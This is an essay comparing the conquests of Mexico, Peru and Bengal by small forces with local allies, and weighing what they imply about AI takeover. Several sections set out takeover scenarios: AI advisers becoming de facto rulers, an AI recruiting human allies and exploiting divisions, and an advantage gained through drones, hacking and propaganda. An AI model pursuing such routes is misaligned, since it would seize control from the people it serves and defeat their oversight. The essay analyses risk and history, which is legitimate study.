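# Local allies in small-force colonial conquests, and what they imply about AI takeover

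## The conquests of Mexico, Peru and Bengal in outline

Between 1519 and 1765, small European forces took control of three large and populous states. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, and a little over two years later he held the ruins of the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire, in the Andes, with 168 soldiers. Bengal was one of the richest provinces of the Mughal Empire in India. The English East India Company, a trading firm with a few forts near the coast, gained the right to collect the province's taxes by winning two battles.

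Historians have long argued about how so few people managed these conquests. More recently, people who study the risks of artificial intelligence have taken up the question. They worry about an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human societies against people's wishes, and the conquests look like evidence on whether a newcomer that starts small could do this. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, made the comparison directly and warned at the top that he was not a historian.

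### Mexico, 1519–1521

The basic political unit of central Mexico was the altepetl, usually translated as "city-state". By the definition in *City-States and Imperial Rule* (Berdan 2014), a town was an altepetl only if it had a legitimate ruling dynasty, a sense of its own autonomy (even if it was not fully autonomous), control over local land and labour, a founding legend, and a patron god with a temple. A council of nobles chose the king from the men of the royal family who had proved themselves in war. In 1428 Tenochtitlan, an island city on the site of modern Mexico City, joined with Texcoco and Tlacopan to form the Triple Alliance, usually called the Aztec Empire. According to *Aztec Culture* (Smith 2006), it went on to conquer more than 500 city-states, and it mostly left them to govern themselves. A conquered king kept his throne if he acknowledged the emperor and paid tribute in cloth,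 food and other goods. Governing through existing rulers and officials in this way is called indirect rule.

The people of Tenochtitlan were the Mexica. Fitch (2004), in *Some Interpretive Ideas*, considers "Aztecs" a common but wrong name for them. Other scholars keep the word but use it more broadly. Kellogg (2024), in *Introduction*, uses "Mexica" for the people of Tenochtitlan and its twin city Tlatelolco, and "Aztec" for all the related peoples of the Basin of Mexico. Smith also counts as Aztecs the people of Tlaxcala, a Nahuatl-speaking region to the east that the Triple Alliance had surrounded but never conquered. The Tlaxcalans helped to destroy the Aztec Empire, so "Mexica" is the clearer name for the people of Tenochtitlan.

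Cortés sailed from Cuba in February 1519 and went on to conquer Mexico against the orders of his superior, Diego Velázquez, the island's governor. At a muster on the island of Cozumel he counted 508 soldiers, about a hundred sailors and sixteen horses; thirteen of the soldiers had muskets and thirty-two had crossbows. He reached San Juan de Ulúa, on the Gulf coast, on April 20, according to the timeline in Newberry Library's *Europeans Invade the Aztec Empire*. Near there he met the people of Cempoala, whom the Mexica had recently subdued by force and who asked him for protection. In his *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, he wrote that their province had fifty towns and fifty thousand warriors. He had good reason to inflate the number, since he was writing to win the king's approval for an expedition that Velázquez wanted to stop.

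Cortés ran his ships aground so that nobody could go home, left 150 men on the coast, and in the middle of August 1519 marched inland with fifteen horsemen and three hundred foot soldiers. Some Cempoalans went with him and urged him towards Tlaxcala, whose people they described as deadly enemies of the Mexica emperor, Moctezuma. The Tlaxcalans attacked him, but after a hard war they let him into their city on September 18 and made an alliance with him. In October the Spaniards massacred more than a hundred unarmed nobles at Cholula, and on November 8 they entered Tenochtitlan peacefully. Shortly afterwards they took Moctezuma prisoner.

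This occupation lasted less than eight months. Velázquez sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to bring Cortés back, and Cortés marched to the coast, defeated it, and took the survivors into his own army. While he was away, his deputy, Pedro de Alvarado, massacred Mexica nobles during a religious festival, and the city revolted. On the night of June 30, 1520, the Spaniards fought their way out. Cortés lost two thirds of his men, according to Fitch, and retreated to Tlaxcala to recover.

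Cortés gained a powerful ally in Tlaxcala two months before he first saw Tenochtitlan, and more than nine months before the retreat. Kokotajlo's outline wrongly dates the alliance from the retreat. It also describes Tlaxcala as a city that was thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs, but Tlaxcala had stayed outside their empire.

Smallpox reached the Mexica capital before Cortés returned to it. On May 26, 1521 he began a siege with Spanish reinforcements, a small fleet of boats on the lake, and allied warriors who far outnumbered the Spaniards. It ended on August 13, when the besiegers captured Cuauhtémoc, the last emperor. By then they had largely levelled the city. Fitch objects to textbooks that end the story in November 1519, and adds that the Spaniards needed the rest of the century to conquer what is now Mexico.

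### Peru, 1532–1572

The Inca Empire was about a century old when Pizarro arrived, and its government reached further into daily life than that of the Triple Alliance. An emperor, the Sapa Inca, ruled from Cuzco in the southern highlands of Peru, and Inca nobles governed the provinces. Under them, hereditary local lords called kurakas went on leading their own communities. Their main duty to the state was to supply labour from households, which farmed the state's fields, wove its cloth, served in its armies and built its roads. The Incas also moved whole communities from one province to another, partly to break up resistance, but they still depended on the kurakas. Many of the peoples the kurakas led, such as the Cañari in the north, had been Inca subjects for only a few generations and remembered being conquered.

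Pizarro arrived in the last months of a war between two sons of the dead emperor Huayna Capac. Atahualpa, one of the sons, had just won when Pizarro's 168 men, 62 of them on horseback, ambushed and captured him in the town square of Cajamarca on November 16, 1532. They executed him in July 1533 and marched on Cuzco with fighters from several peoples, including the Cañari, Huanca and Chachapoya, who had grievances against the Incas or against Atahualpa's side in the war. They took the city in November 1533.

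The Spaniards then gave the throne to Manco Inca, another son of Huayna Capac. He was a puppet ruler, meaning a local ruler whom an invader keeps or installs to govern in the invader's interest. In 1536 he slipped away and raised an army, and on May 6 he began a ten-month siege of Cuzco. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, as Kokotajlo notes, but could not retake the city, which Spaniards and local fighters defended together under Pizarro's brother Hernando.

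Manco withdrew in 1537 to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains north-west of Cuzco, and founded a smaller Inca state that outlived him by 28 years. While it survived, the conquerors also fought one another. Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's partner, went to war with the Pizarro brothers over Cuzco and was killed, and Almagro's followers later murdered Pizarro. In 1572 the Spanish viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, sent an expedition that captured Vilcabamba. Its last ruler, Manco's son Túpac Amaru, was executed in Cuzco that September.

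### Bengal, 1757–1765

The Mughal emperors, who ruled most of India from the north, put two senior officials in each province. A governor commanded the troops and kept order, while a revenue officer, the diwan, handled the taxes and answered separately to the emperor, so that neither man could easily build up his own power. Landholders called zamindars collected the taxes from the villages. After the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707, this arrangement decayed. Governors of rich provinces took control of both offices, kept more of the revenue and passed their posts on to relatives, though they still acknowledged the emperor in Delhi and wanted his seal on their titles. The governor of Bengal had the title of nawab, and by the 1750s he was a king in most respects, ruling something like 30 million people.

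The East India Company had traded in Bengal since the seventeenth century, and its headquarters there was a fort at Calcutta. In 1756 a new nawab, Siraj ud-Daula, captured the fort. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook it, and in February 1757 the nawab signed a treaty that restored the Company's trading privileges. But on June 23 Clive fought the nawab's army at the village of Plassey. He had about 3,100 men, including some 750 British soldiers and 2,100 sepoys, Indian infantrymen whom the Company paid, drilled and armed in the European way. Estimates of the nawab's army run to about 50,000, but Mir Jafar, one of its chief commanders, had made a secret bargain with the Company. He held his troops back, and the Company made him nawab after the battle.

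Three years later the Company replaced Mir Jafar with Mir Qasim, who began to act independently, and by 1763 the two sides were at war. Mir Qasim allied with the nawab of Awadh, the province upriver, and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. In October 1764 about 7,000 Company troops defeated their combined army of roughly 40,000 at Buxar. In the Treaty of Allahabad the following August, the emperor granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and neighbouring Bihar and Orissa. Formally the Company had only taken up the old Mughal post of diwan, but it now had the revenue of one of the wealthiest regions in India and could spend it on soldiers.

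After taking Bengal, the East India Company fought a series of wars against the other large Indian powers over the next half century. It ended the independence of Mysore, in the south, in 1799 and broke the Maratha Confederacy, in the west and centre, in 1818. Many Indian princes kept their thrones under its supervision. The Company governed until 1858, when the British Crown took over.

### The three conquests compared

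The population figures are rough and disputed. For Mexico, Smith estimates that the Aztec peoples of the central highlands numbered a little over 3 million, while Macmillan's *The Aztec Empire*, a textbook chapter, puts the empire's core at 5 to 6 million. The Incas left no census that anyone can read with confidence. The definition of "control" is also debatable. The table uses the fall of the capital or, for Bengal, the grant of tax rights, but a later date would be equally defensible for Peru.

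| Conquest | Invaders | Main dates | Rough population | Time from arrival to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Cortés, with about 500 soldiers | Landing, April 1519; expulsion from Tenochtitlan, June 1520; fall of the city, August 1521 | 3 to 6 million | A little over 2 years |
| Peru | Pizarro, with 168 soldiers | Capture of Atahualpa, November 1532; capture of Cuzco, November 1533; Manco Inca's revolt, 1536; fall of Vilcabamba, 1572 | Most estimates between 6 and 14 million | 1 year to the capital, 40 to the last Inca stronghold |
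| Bengal | East India Company, with about 3,100 troops at Plassey, most of them Indian | Plassey, June 1757; Buxar, October 1764; tax rights, August 1765 | About 30 million in Bengal | More than a century from the first trading posts, 8 years from Plassey |

Cortés and Pizarro led expeditions into countries that hardly any European had seen, whereas the East India Company's men had done business with Bengali merchants, bankers and officials for generations before they fought a nawab.

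### Allies and auxiliaries

In all three places, people from the region fought for the invaders, and others carried the invaders' food and guns. The term "local forces" covers all of them. Among these, historians distinguish allies from auxiliaries, mostly by who gives the orders.

An ally is a local state or people that fights beside the invader under its own leaders and for its own ends. Tlaxcala is the standard example. Its lords had been at war with the Mexica long before the Spaniards arrived, and Fitch thinks they expected the Spaniards to help them win. An auxiliary is a local soldier who serves under the invader's command, usually for pay, as the sepoys did at Plassey. The invader has to keep bargaining with an ally, because an ally can take its army home if it decides the war no longer suits it. An auxiliary who leaves is a deserter, but the invader has to keep finding the money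 for his wages.

Real cases are not always so easy to classify. Cortés told the king in a single sentence that the Cempoalans wished to become his vassals and that they wished to form an alliance. He also took several of their leading men on the march as hostages for the safety of the Spaniards he had left on the coast. The Cempoalans had asked for his help and had their own quarrel with Moctezuma, so "ally" fits them better, despite the hostages. The local fighters inside Cuzco in 1536 are harder to classify. Some were there because their lords had chosen the Spanish side, and others because a Spaniard had brought them.

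Mir Jafar, by contrast, helped the Company at Plassey by not fighting, and he then governed Bengal only as long as the Company allowed it. The invaders needed local people after the battles as well as during them. In central Mexico also, as Smith points out, the Spaniards modelled their territorial administration on the altepetl, and much of the work of local government stayed where it had been.

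The famous figures of 500 men for Mexico and 168 for Peru leave out nearly all of these people. Who fought and governed, and would the invaders have won without them?

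## The case that small forces have toppled empires

The best-known English account of the conquest of Mexico is probably still the one the Boston historian William H. Prescott published in 1843. He called the conquest "the subversion of a great empire by a handful of adventurers" and admitted that it sounded more like romance than sober history. According to Peterson's *History of the Conquest of Mexico*, an encyclopedia essay on the book, Prescott credited the victory to science and discipline, which he thought had beaten courage and numbers. He also placed it in a long contest between West and East that went back to the Greeks and Persians, a view few historians would accept now. But Prescott did not think Cortés could have won alone. He wrote that the Aztec monarchy "fell by the hands of its own subjects", directed by Europeans, and he thought a united empire might have held out. So this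 classic account already has local people doing much of the fighting, but it gives the credit to the Europeans who led them.

Jared Diamond made Peru the central example in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), which has sold millions of copies. He asked why Pizarro came to Cajamarca and captured Atahualpa, when no Inca had gone to Spain and captured its king. The immediate causes he gave were the Spaniards' steel, horses, guns, ocean-going ships, writing and some resistance to the diseases they carried. He traced these advantages to geography. Eurasia had more plants and animals that were easy to domesticate, and fewer barriers to the spread of crops and inventions, so its peoples farmed earlier and lived in larger, denser societies. On this account Pizarro's personal qualities hardly matter. Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, objects that popular writers, Diamond above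 all, exaggerate what happened there. Prescott and the modern historian John Hemming were more cautious, and treated the ambush as one important moment in a long conquest.

### Hoffman and the gunpowder lead

The economic historian Philip Hoffman asks the same question about the whole world in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). He estimates that Europeans controlled 35 percent of the globe by 1800, counting Europe itself and its former colonies, and 84 percent by 1914. Industry cannot be the whole answer, since it had barely started in Britain by 1800. Neither can disease, since the peoples of Asia had the same immunity as the Europeans. Hoffman's answer is gunpowder technology, which he said in Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016) "allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence".

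Hoffman's definition of technology covers much more than guns. It includes swords, lances, armour and pikes, and also drill, supply and discipline under fire. Leaving those out, he thinks, would be like studying computers by looking only at the hardware. He can therefore say that technology won Peru, even though Pizarro's greatest advantage was his horsemen's swords and lances. Experience counts too, and over half of Pizarro's men had probably fought Native Americans before. For Mexico, Hoffman points to the thirteen brigantines, small armed galleys that Cortés built for the siege of Tenochtitlan. Archers in canoes could shoot at anyone who attacked along the city's causeways, and the brigantines could stop the canoes.

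Gunpowder came from China, but Europeans became better at using it. Hoffman's *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* argues that European rulers were in a winner-take-all tournament in which spending more improved a ruler's odds, so they spent heavily on war and got better at it as they fought. War alone was not enough, and in a History News Network interview, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, he denied that Europe had fought more than other parts of the world. Publishers Weekly's review, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, lists his four conditions: frequent wars, a low political cost of raising taxes and loans for them, heavy use of gunpowder in place of older weapons, and few obstacles to adopting new methods. China, India, Japan, Russia and the Ottoman Empire each lacked at least one.

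Hoffman defines technology to include everything that made victory more likely, from weapons to administration, so it is hard to see what evidence could count against the claim that technology won. He writes that 190 conquistadors withstood Manco Inca's siege of Cuzco by over 100,000 men, but mentions their native allies only in a footnote. Cajamarca supports his case better. By his account, Pizarro had no native allies there when 167 men crushed an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 and captured the emperor.

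### The conquistadors as counterexamples

Prescott, Diamond and Hoffman wanted to explain the past, but Kokotajlo used the same events in 2020 to argue against the belief that nobody can take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. An AI would probably begin in a laboratory with very little money, so on this view it would need godlike technology, or a period in which its power grew much faster than the rest of the world's. He had heard versions of this from Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, two researchers who study how AI may develop. He later called one version "the China argument". In this version, China is far more capable than any single person and still cannot take over the world, so an AI would have to be far more capable than the most capable person.

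Kokotajlo's third case, beside Cortés and Pizarro, is Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from states that also had cannons. Kokotajlo first learned of him the morning he began writing, by searching for other cases from around the same time, which he expected to exist if the two Spaniards were part of a pattern. He thinks this answers the charge of cherry-picking, because three such conquerors from one small region in one generation can hardly be a coincidence.

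It is a fairly weak test, since he went looking for a success. When someone at a later talk asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar.

The first of his two explanations for the successes is technology, though he doesn't think the lead was overwhelming. Horses, steel armour and gunpowder were new to the Mexica and the Incas, but Spaniards still died in battle, and their guns were slow. In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo put the reloading time at two minutes and added that many Spaniards gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

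Kokotajlo argues that equipment could not have been enough. Suppose Cortés had given 500 local warriors all his equipment, trained them until they were expert with it, and gone home. Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did.

He thinks they would have lacked "strategic and diplomatic cunning". The conquistadors made ambitious plans that worked. They knew how to persuade local people to ally with them, and when they could get away with breaking their word. He attributes this to experience, because it would be strange if one corner of Europe had produced so many born commanders at once. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, the Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century sailing down the coast of Africa and building forts. The people they met had no such practice with strangers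 from overseas. Diamond had similarly argued that writing gave the Spaniards a store of knowledge about how other people behave. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk objected that Pizarro could not read, and that the Aztecs had writing and still let Cortés kidnap their emperor. That objection does not apply to experience passed on by word of mouth.

The thought experiment does not isolate the effect of cunning, though, because the 500 warriors would also have lacked a king across the sea. Kokotajlo allows that the claim to represent a large state may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience. A local lord deciding whether to join Cortés had good reason to wonder how many more ships were coming.

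Another objection is that the equipment might have been enough. One reader quoted a military historian who thinks Native American armies were thousands of years behind Old World armies, so a Roman legion able to cross the Atlantic would have had many of the same advantages. If that is right, 500 well-trained Tlaxcalans with horses and steel might have done very well. Kokotajlo replied that he could perhaps be convinced of this.

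### Four lessons for AI

The post concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, has technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents', knows very little about the place it is invading, and is internally divided.

Kokotajlo applies each of these to AI. On resources, he suggests that people should picture a faction of humans with AI advisers fighting a faction without them, rather than a war of humans against robots. The faction with advisers might win, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers, using the people who obey them to suppress the rest. On technology, he thinks better software for flying drones, hacking computers and writing propaganda could give an AI a large enough advantage without any new physical inventions. On knowledge, he points out that Cortés invaded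 based on rumours and learned as he went, as a capable AI could.

Kokotajlo's treatment of disunity is less convincing. Spaniards fought other Spaniards in both Mexico and Peru, and he asks why no local ruler played them off against one another and came out on top. He answers that cunning was part of it "but mostly other things", and that the Spaniards were presumably united in the ways that mattered, but he does not say what those ways were. Yet much of what his argument has to explain is how the Spaniards divided their opponents when their opponents could not divide them.

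### Predictions made before reading the histories

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, replied that epidemics explained much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo added a caveat to the post: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He had based the post on Wikipedia articles, so he decided to read proper histories, starting with 1,400 pages of Prescott. Early in his reading, he published a list of predictions about what he would find, most with probabilities, and he later scored them. These are the main predictions about cunning and technology.

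| Prediction | Confidence | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés knew more than the Mexica leaders about earlier encounters between Europeans and Americans | 90% | Probably, but the gap was smaller than he expected |
| The Mexica understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
| The Mexica were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
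| In Mexico, steel armour mattered most, then horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | Horses came first, and ships may have been necessary |
| Pizarro designed his strategy to learn from Cortés | 90% | Yes |
| The Incas had heard nothing of events in Mexico | 50% | Yes |

Kokotajlo also found that the Inca rulers had made three serious mistakes that news from Mexico might have prevented. They let Pizarro past their defences, walked unarmed into his ambush, and went on obeying Atahualpa after the Spaniards had captured him. He concluded that Cortés would have had well over a 10 percent chance of success without disease. After reading three long histories in all, he withdrew the caveat and wrote that his original claims had been correct.

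To his credit, he wrote the predictions down first. But he marked his own answers, against criteria that one reader called vague, and he took the verdicts from a historian who wrote in the 1840s. The verdicts also give less support to cunning than his summary suggests. He marked the prediction closest to his own explanation, that the Mexica were worse at diplomacy, as "unclear", and their intelligence-gathering was better than he expected. His best evidence is that Pizarro had an information advantage in Peru, because he knew what had happened in Mexico and Atahualpa did not.

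### Conquest as a diplomatic process

By June 2020 Kokotajlo had a more general model, which he set out in his talk. In this model, a conqueror wins by persuading people to obey, partly by defeating his rivals in battle and partly by offering a better "Schelling point" than they do. A Schelling point is an option that people settle on because each expects the others to. For example, a town may submit to a claimant it dislikes if it thinks all its neighbours are about to submit. The conqueror can begin with a small fight, because "each victory gets you more allies which you can deploy in the next battle", as Kokotajlo put it, and beaten rivals can become allies.

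Arithmetic makes the idea plausible. A force of 500 that doubled with every victory would pass 100,000 after eight victories. It would never have to beat an army hundreds of times its size, because it would be large itself by the time it met the largest army. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one reader compared this to wealth, saying that the richest people are not a million times cleverer than everyone else but have enough of an edge to stay on top of something that keeps growing. Kokotajlo agreed. If conquest works like this, how much a conqueror gains depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on the conqueror's initial advantage.

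Another reader asked why, in that case, nobody has ever conquered the whole world. Part of the reply was that large empires struggle with distance, language and loyalty, so they eventually stop growing. A harder objection is that the allies may not have come from the victories at all. The peoples of Mexico were already hostile to one another and looking for partners, so an outsider could find support on arrival, without conquering anybody. Cortés had both kinds of ally. The Cempoalans asked for his help at the outset, whereas the Tlaxcalans joined him only after fighting him.

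Kokotajlo can make this case without playing down the allies. His outline of the last assault on Tenochtitlan gives Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent of the army or less. He takes these numbers as evidence for his view, because Cortés arrived with no claim on anyone's loyalty in Mexico, and two years later he had a huge army fighting on his side and came out as its master. But the same numbers fit a different story, in which a large coalition of Mexico's own peoples, joined by some Spaniards, defeated the Mexica.

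What the conquest implies for AI depends a good deal on which story is closer to the truth. If Cortés built the coalition through skill, another skilful newcomer might build one somewhere else, and Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on AI risk, has since argued that AI systems could recruit human allies. If the coalition mostly existed already and Cortés gave it an occasion to attack, a newcomer's chances depend much more on the quarrels it happens to find. Choosing between the two stories requires knowing who planned the campaigns, who supplied them, and what the allied lords thought they were doing.

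## The case that local armies did the conquering

Many historians of Spanish America no longer ask how a few hundred men beat an empire, because they don't think a few hundred men did it. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Dyck (2024) calls the question misleading and complains that scholars have kept asking it for most of five centuries. Matthew Restall, who did the most to bring this view to general readers, argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that thousands of native and Black fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors they fought beside. He adds that native people saw the conquest as a civil war among themselves, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

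The second claim is much stronger than the first. Sepoys outnumbered the British at Plassey too, but they were auxiliaries, and Plassey isn't usually described as their victory over the nawab. In Restall's view, lords such as those of Tlaxcala were fighting a war of their own. Dyck reports that in 2021 Restall regretted even the phrase "native allies", because he thought it put the Spaniards at the centre when many local leaders had made the alliances themselves. Stefan Rinke, whose history of the fall of Tenochtitlan Dyck also reviews, treats the siege as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region.

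*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, was less favorable. The reviewer thought earlier historians had already refuted much of what Restall attacked, and that Restall sometimes set up straw men. The criticism has some merit, since even Prescott described local people doing much of the fighting. But the older story persists in Hoffman's account of Cuzco.

### How the allies dropped out of the record

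Much of what people know about the conquests comes from men who were asking for a reward. After a conquest, a Spaniard sent the crown a *probanza de mérito*, or "proof of merit", in which he described the new land and asked for an office, a title or a pension. Restall explains, in a passage reprinted in Far Outliers' *Origins of the Conquistador Genre* (2012), that petitioners had to promote their own deeds and play down everyone else's. As a result, he writes, native allies and Africans became nearly invisible, and a long, messy process became a series of bold acts by individuals.

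The crown did check these claims. According to Vallen (2019), the petitioner gave the royal high court an account of his own services and of the rank and deeds of his parents and grandparents. A judge then questioned witnesses who knew the family and used their answers to decide whether the petitioner deserved a reward. This procedure was more likely to expose a petitioner who had invented a battle than one who had left out the thousands of Tlaxcalans who fought beside him.

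Thousands of these petitions survive. Most are a page or two long, and many have probably never been read. But a few were very influential, and Restall counts Cortés's letters to the king among them. The letters sold well in at least five languages, and the crown banned them because it feared Cortés was becoming too popular.

Cortés sometimes acknowledged local forces, as when he boasted about the Cempoalans' warriors. A conqueror who brought in many new vassals looked more worth backing. But he had less to gain from saying that the vassals had plans of their own.

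Later scholars had other motives for playing down the allies. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a collection on the subject, the introduction points out that Spanish scholars who wanted to justify Spain's rule did this, and so did anti-Spanish scholars of the post-colonial period, for different reasons.

### What native petitions and paintings add

In the 1970s, James Lockhart and other historians began reading documents that native people had written in their own languages, using the Roman alphabet. Dyck traces the New Conquest History, a movement that took shape in the 1990s, to this work. The American Historical Association session abstract *The New Conquest History* describes the movement as a shift in attention from commanders such as Cortés and Pizarro to ordinary members of the expeditions, women and native allies.

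*Indian Conquistadors* (Matthew and Oudijk 2007), the collection that StrategyPage reviewed, contains essays of this kind on Mexico and Central America. Gallup-Diaz (2010), reviewing the collection, describes how much the Spaniards depended on native people after Tenochtitlan fell. Thousands, and sometimes tens of thousands, went with them to Guatemala and western Mexico as warriors, carriers, cooks and settlers. Some were forced labourers, but local leaders had raised many of the others. In one essay, Oudijk and Restall argue that these campaigns continued an older pattern in which one conquest led to the next. They infer that the Spaniards also followed existing native routes, because local lords and guides usually led the way.

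Some communities painted their history on large cloths called *lienzos*. Florine Asselbergs studied three of them for the same book and found that the painters showed the alliance with the Spaniards the same way earlier painters had shown pre-Spanish conquests. The painters presented their own people as the victors.

Paintings are poor evidence of numbers, but a legal file from Guatemala is better. *«Por ser valientes»* (Matthew 2015) examines the file, which has 423 folios dating from 1564 to 1576. The leaders of Ciudad Vieja, a colony of native veterans from central and southern Mexico, wanted the crown to exempt their people from tribute. Spanish officials classed them as Indians, but the leaders filed a *probanza* in the same form that Spanish conquistadors used. In the first round, 22 Spaniards and seven Nahuas (members of the Nahuatl-speaking peoples of central Mexico) testified for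 them.

Their figures are much higher than those in the standard chronicle. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier who wrote one of the main Spanish accounts, said Pedro de Alvarado had 300 native allies when he left Mexico City for Guatemala. Francisco Oçelote, a Tlaxcalan, testified that two or three thousand people marched south with Alvarado from Tehuantepec, a town on the way, grouped by altepetl under their own captains. A Spanish witness, Pedro Gonzáles Nájera, put the number of allies at about seven thousand, though he may have been adding several campaigns together. Matthew thinks Díaz could be right about the day Alvarado left, since many more people joined on the road. Her working figure is about four thousand native fighters to 300 or 400 Spaniards.

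The petitioners had a financial reason to exaggerate, they chose the witnesses, and some of the events had happened forty years earlier. Still, the highest number came from a Spanish veteran, who had no obvious reason to give others the credit.

The file also includes testimony about command. Pedro de la Lona, who was twenty when he left with Alvarado, marched under a Tlaxcalan lord named don Juan and still recognised his authority more than forty years later. A witness from Chalco remembered the leaders of his altepetl meeting to gather warriors and porters after Cortés and Alvarado arrived. This is good evidence about who raised and led the men, but weaker evidence about who decided to invade Guatemala.

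Native sources need as much care as Spanish ones. Huber and Schwaller (2025), in *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma*, point out that every surviving native text on the conquest was written after it, in most cases decades later, when the writers lived under Spanish rule. Many of them wanted something from the king. Their volume describes Zacarías de Santiago, a Tlaxcalan noble who visited Philip II in 1584 and came home with a coat of arms. Later documents from his region describe him greeting Cortés in 1519, which he cannot have done.

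The record for Peru is thinner. According to Dyck, Covey opens his history of the conquest of the Incas by complaining that few people at the time wrote about the last days of Inca rule, and that most of the printed accounts are by Spaniards who did not take part. Covey does find that thousands of Andean soldiers fought beside the various Spanish factions. He also finds that Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, which suggests that they could gain part of the Spaniards' technological advantage.

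### Collaborators and clients in other empires

In his 1972 essay "Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism", the British historian Ronald Robinson proposed that empires depended on local collaborators from beginning to end. If he was right, the role of local allies in Mexico was not just an accident of how much the Mexica's neighbours disliked them. Robinson, quoted in *Cooperation and Empire* (Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues), used collaborators to explain both how "a handful of European pro-consuls" managed the varied societies of Africa and Asia and how fairly small nationalist elites later persuaded them to leave.

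Robinson argues that a local chief or official had to maintain two bargains, one with the Europeans and one with his own people. The Europeans could offer him trade, arms or protection against his rivals, but he could deliver the taxes and labour they wanted only if his people stayed loyal. If the Europeans asked for too much, he lost his following and became useless to them. So even a very strong empire could demand only so much, and it was in trouble once it ran out of people willing to act as intermediaries.

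Bührer and colleagues think Robinson paid too much attention to elites and drew too sharp a line between colonizer and colonized. They prefer the word "cooperation", partly because "collaboration" reminds German and French readers of the Nazi occupation. But they warn that "cooperation" can obscure how much force was involved. When cooperation failed, colonial states usually tried to impose it with violence, and they obtained some local rulers' written consent the same way.

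By the First World War the armies of the European powers controlled 40 percent of the world's territory and 30 percent of its people. In *Networks of Domination*, MacDonald argues that superior arms are not enough to explain this. Europeans did best, he argues, where they could recruit local collaborators and exploit divisions among elites, which depended on their social ties to those elites. The East India Company, with its long-standing contacts in Bengal, fits this account well. Pizarro fits it less well because, although the elite in Peru was divided, he hardly knew anyone in it when he captured Atahualpa. Perhaps deep enough divisions can make up for a lack of social ties.

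The political scientist J. C. Sharman goes further in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), denying that Europeans had a general military advantage over the large states of Asia and Africa before the nineteenth century. He argues that they mostly kept to the coasts and sea lanes, which the great land empires cared little about, and that they stayed because local rulers tolerated them. Hoffman's figure of 35 percent by 1800 does not refute this, since it includes Europe and the Americas.

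Tanja Bührer's chapter in *Cooperation and Empire* gives an example from Hyderabad, in southern India. The first British diplomats arrived there around 1779, more than twenty years after Plassey. The court saw them as possible clients, or at best as auxiliaries, and they had to follow its rules of diplomacy. The Nizam, Hyderabad's ruler, would cooperate only if the British supplied troops for his own wars. Bengal is harder for Sharman to explain, since the Company won it well before 1800. How much that victory counts against his argument depends on how European the Company's army was.

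### The inference for AI

These scholars were writing about empires, but their argument extends easily to AI. If a small force can conquer only when large numbers of local people fight, carry and govern for it, then a small AI faction would also need large numbers of humans. It would begin with no army or territory, and would need people to do its physical and political work. On this reading the conquests are mildly reassuring, because they suggest that humans could stop a takeover if enough of them refused to help.

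Nobody seems to have worked this argument out in a book or paper. The closest thing is in online discussions of Kokotajlo's comparison, where a few readers brought in Restall and other recent historians, mainly to correct the history. One reader concluded that conquering one region may not help much with the next, since an invader can find local support at the start of each war. Another told Kokotajlo that the answer to how Europeans had conquered such places was "They didn't". He wrote that Cortés and Pizarro had destroyed new and unpopular empires with local help, and that their control over most people remained slight for a long time.

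Kokotajlo replied that what matters is when the local people lose any realistic chance of throwing the invader out, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. This seems to answer "They didn't", but it does not address the point about allies, since a population whose help the invader needs may still have such a chance.

The weak step in the reassuring argument is the claim that humans could refuse to help. The peoples of Mexico could have refused too, but they were too divided to do it together. Restall's correction weakens the argument further. If local lords sought out the newcomers, Cortés needed less cunning than Kokotajlo credits him with, and people with quarrels of their own might similarly approach an AI.

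It also doesn't help much if people can see where things are going. Bührer and colleagues describe Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the Mughals and the nawabs of Bengal. He wrote that Company misrule was draining the province of its wealth, and he did not believe the British would ever govern it well, yet he offered them his services in the 1770s.

Cortés could not manufacture soldiers, but an AI might eventually have machines to do what the Tlaxcalans did. History therefore can't settle whether an AI would need human allies.

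### Where the two views part

The two views differ on several narrower questions, including whether Cortés or Pizarro could have won with only their own men, and how much of the credit given to European and local soldiers belongs to smallpox. In India, the dispute is whether the Company created a new sort of army or hired men whom any rich ruler could have hired. It also matters whether the invaded states were unusually divided when the Europeans arrived, because a divided opponent makes an invader look more capable than he is.

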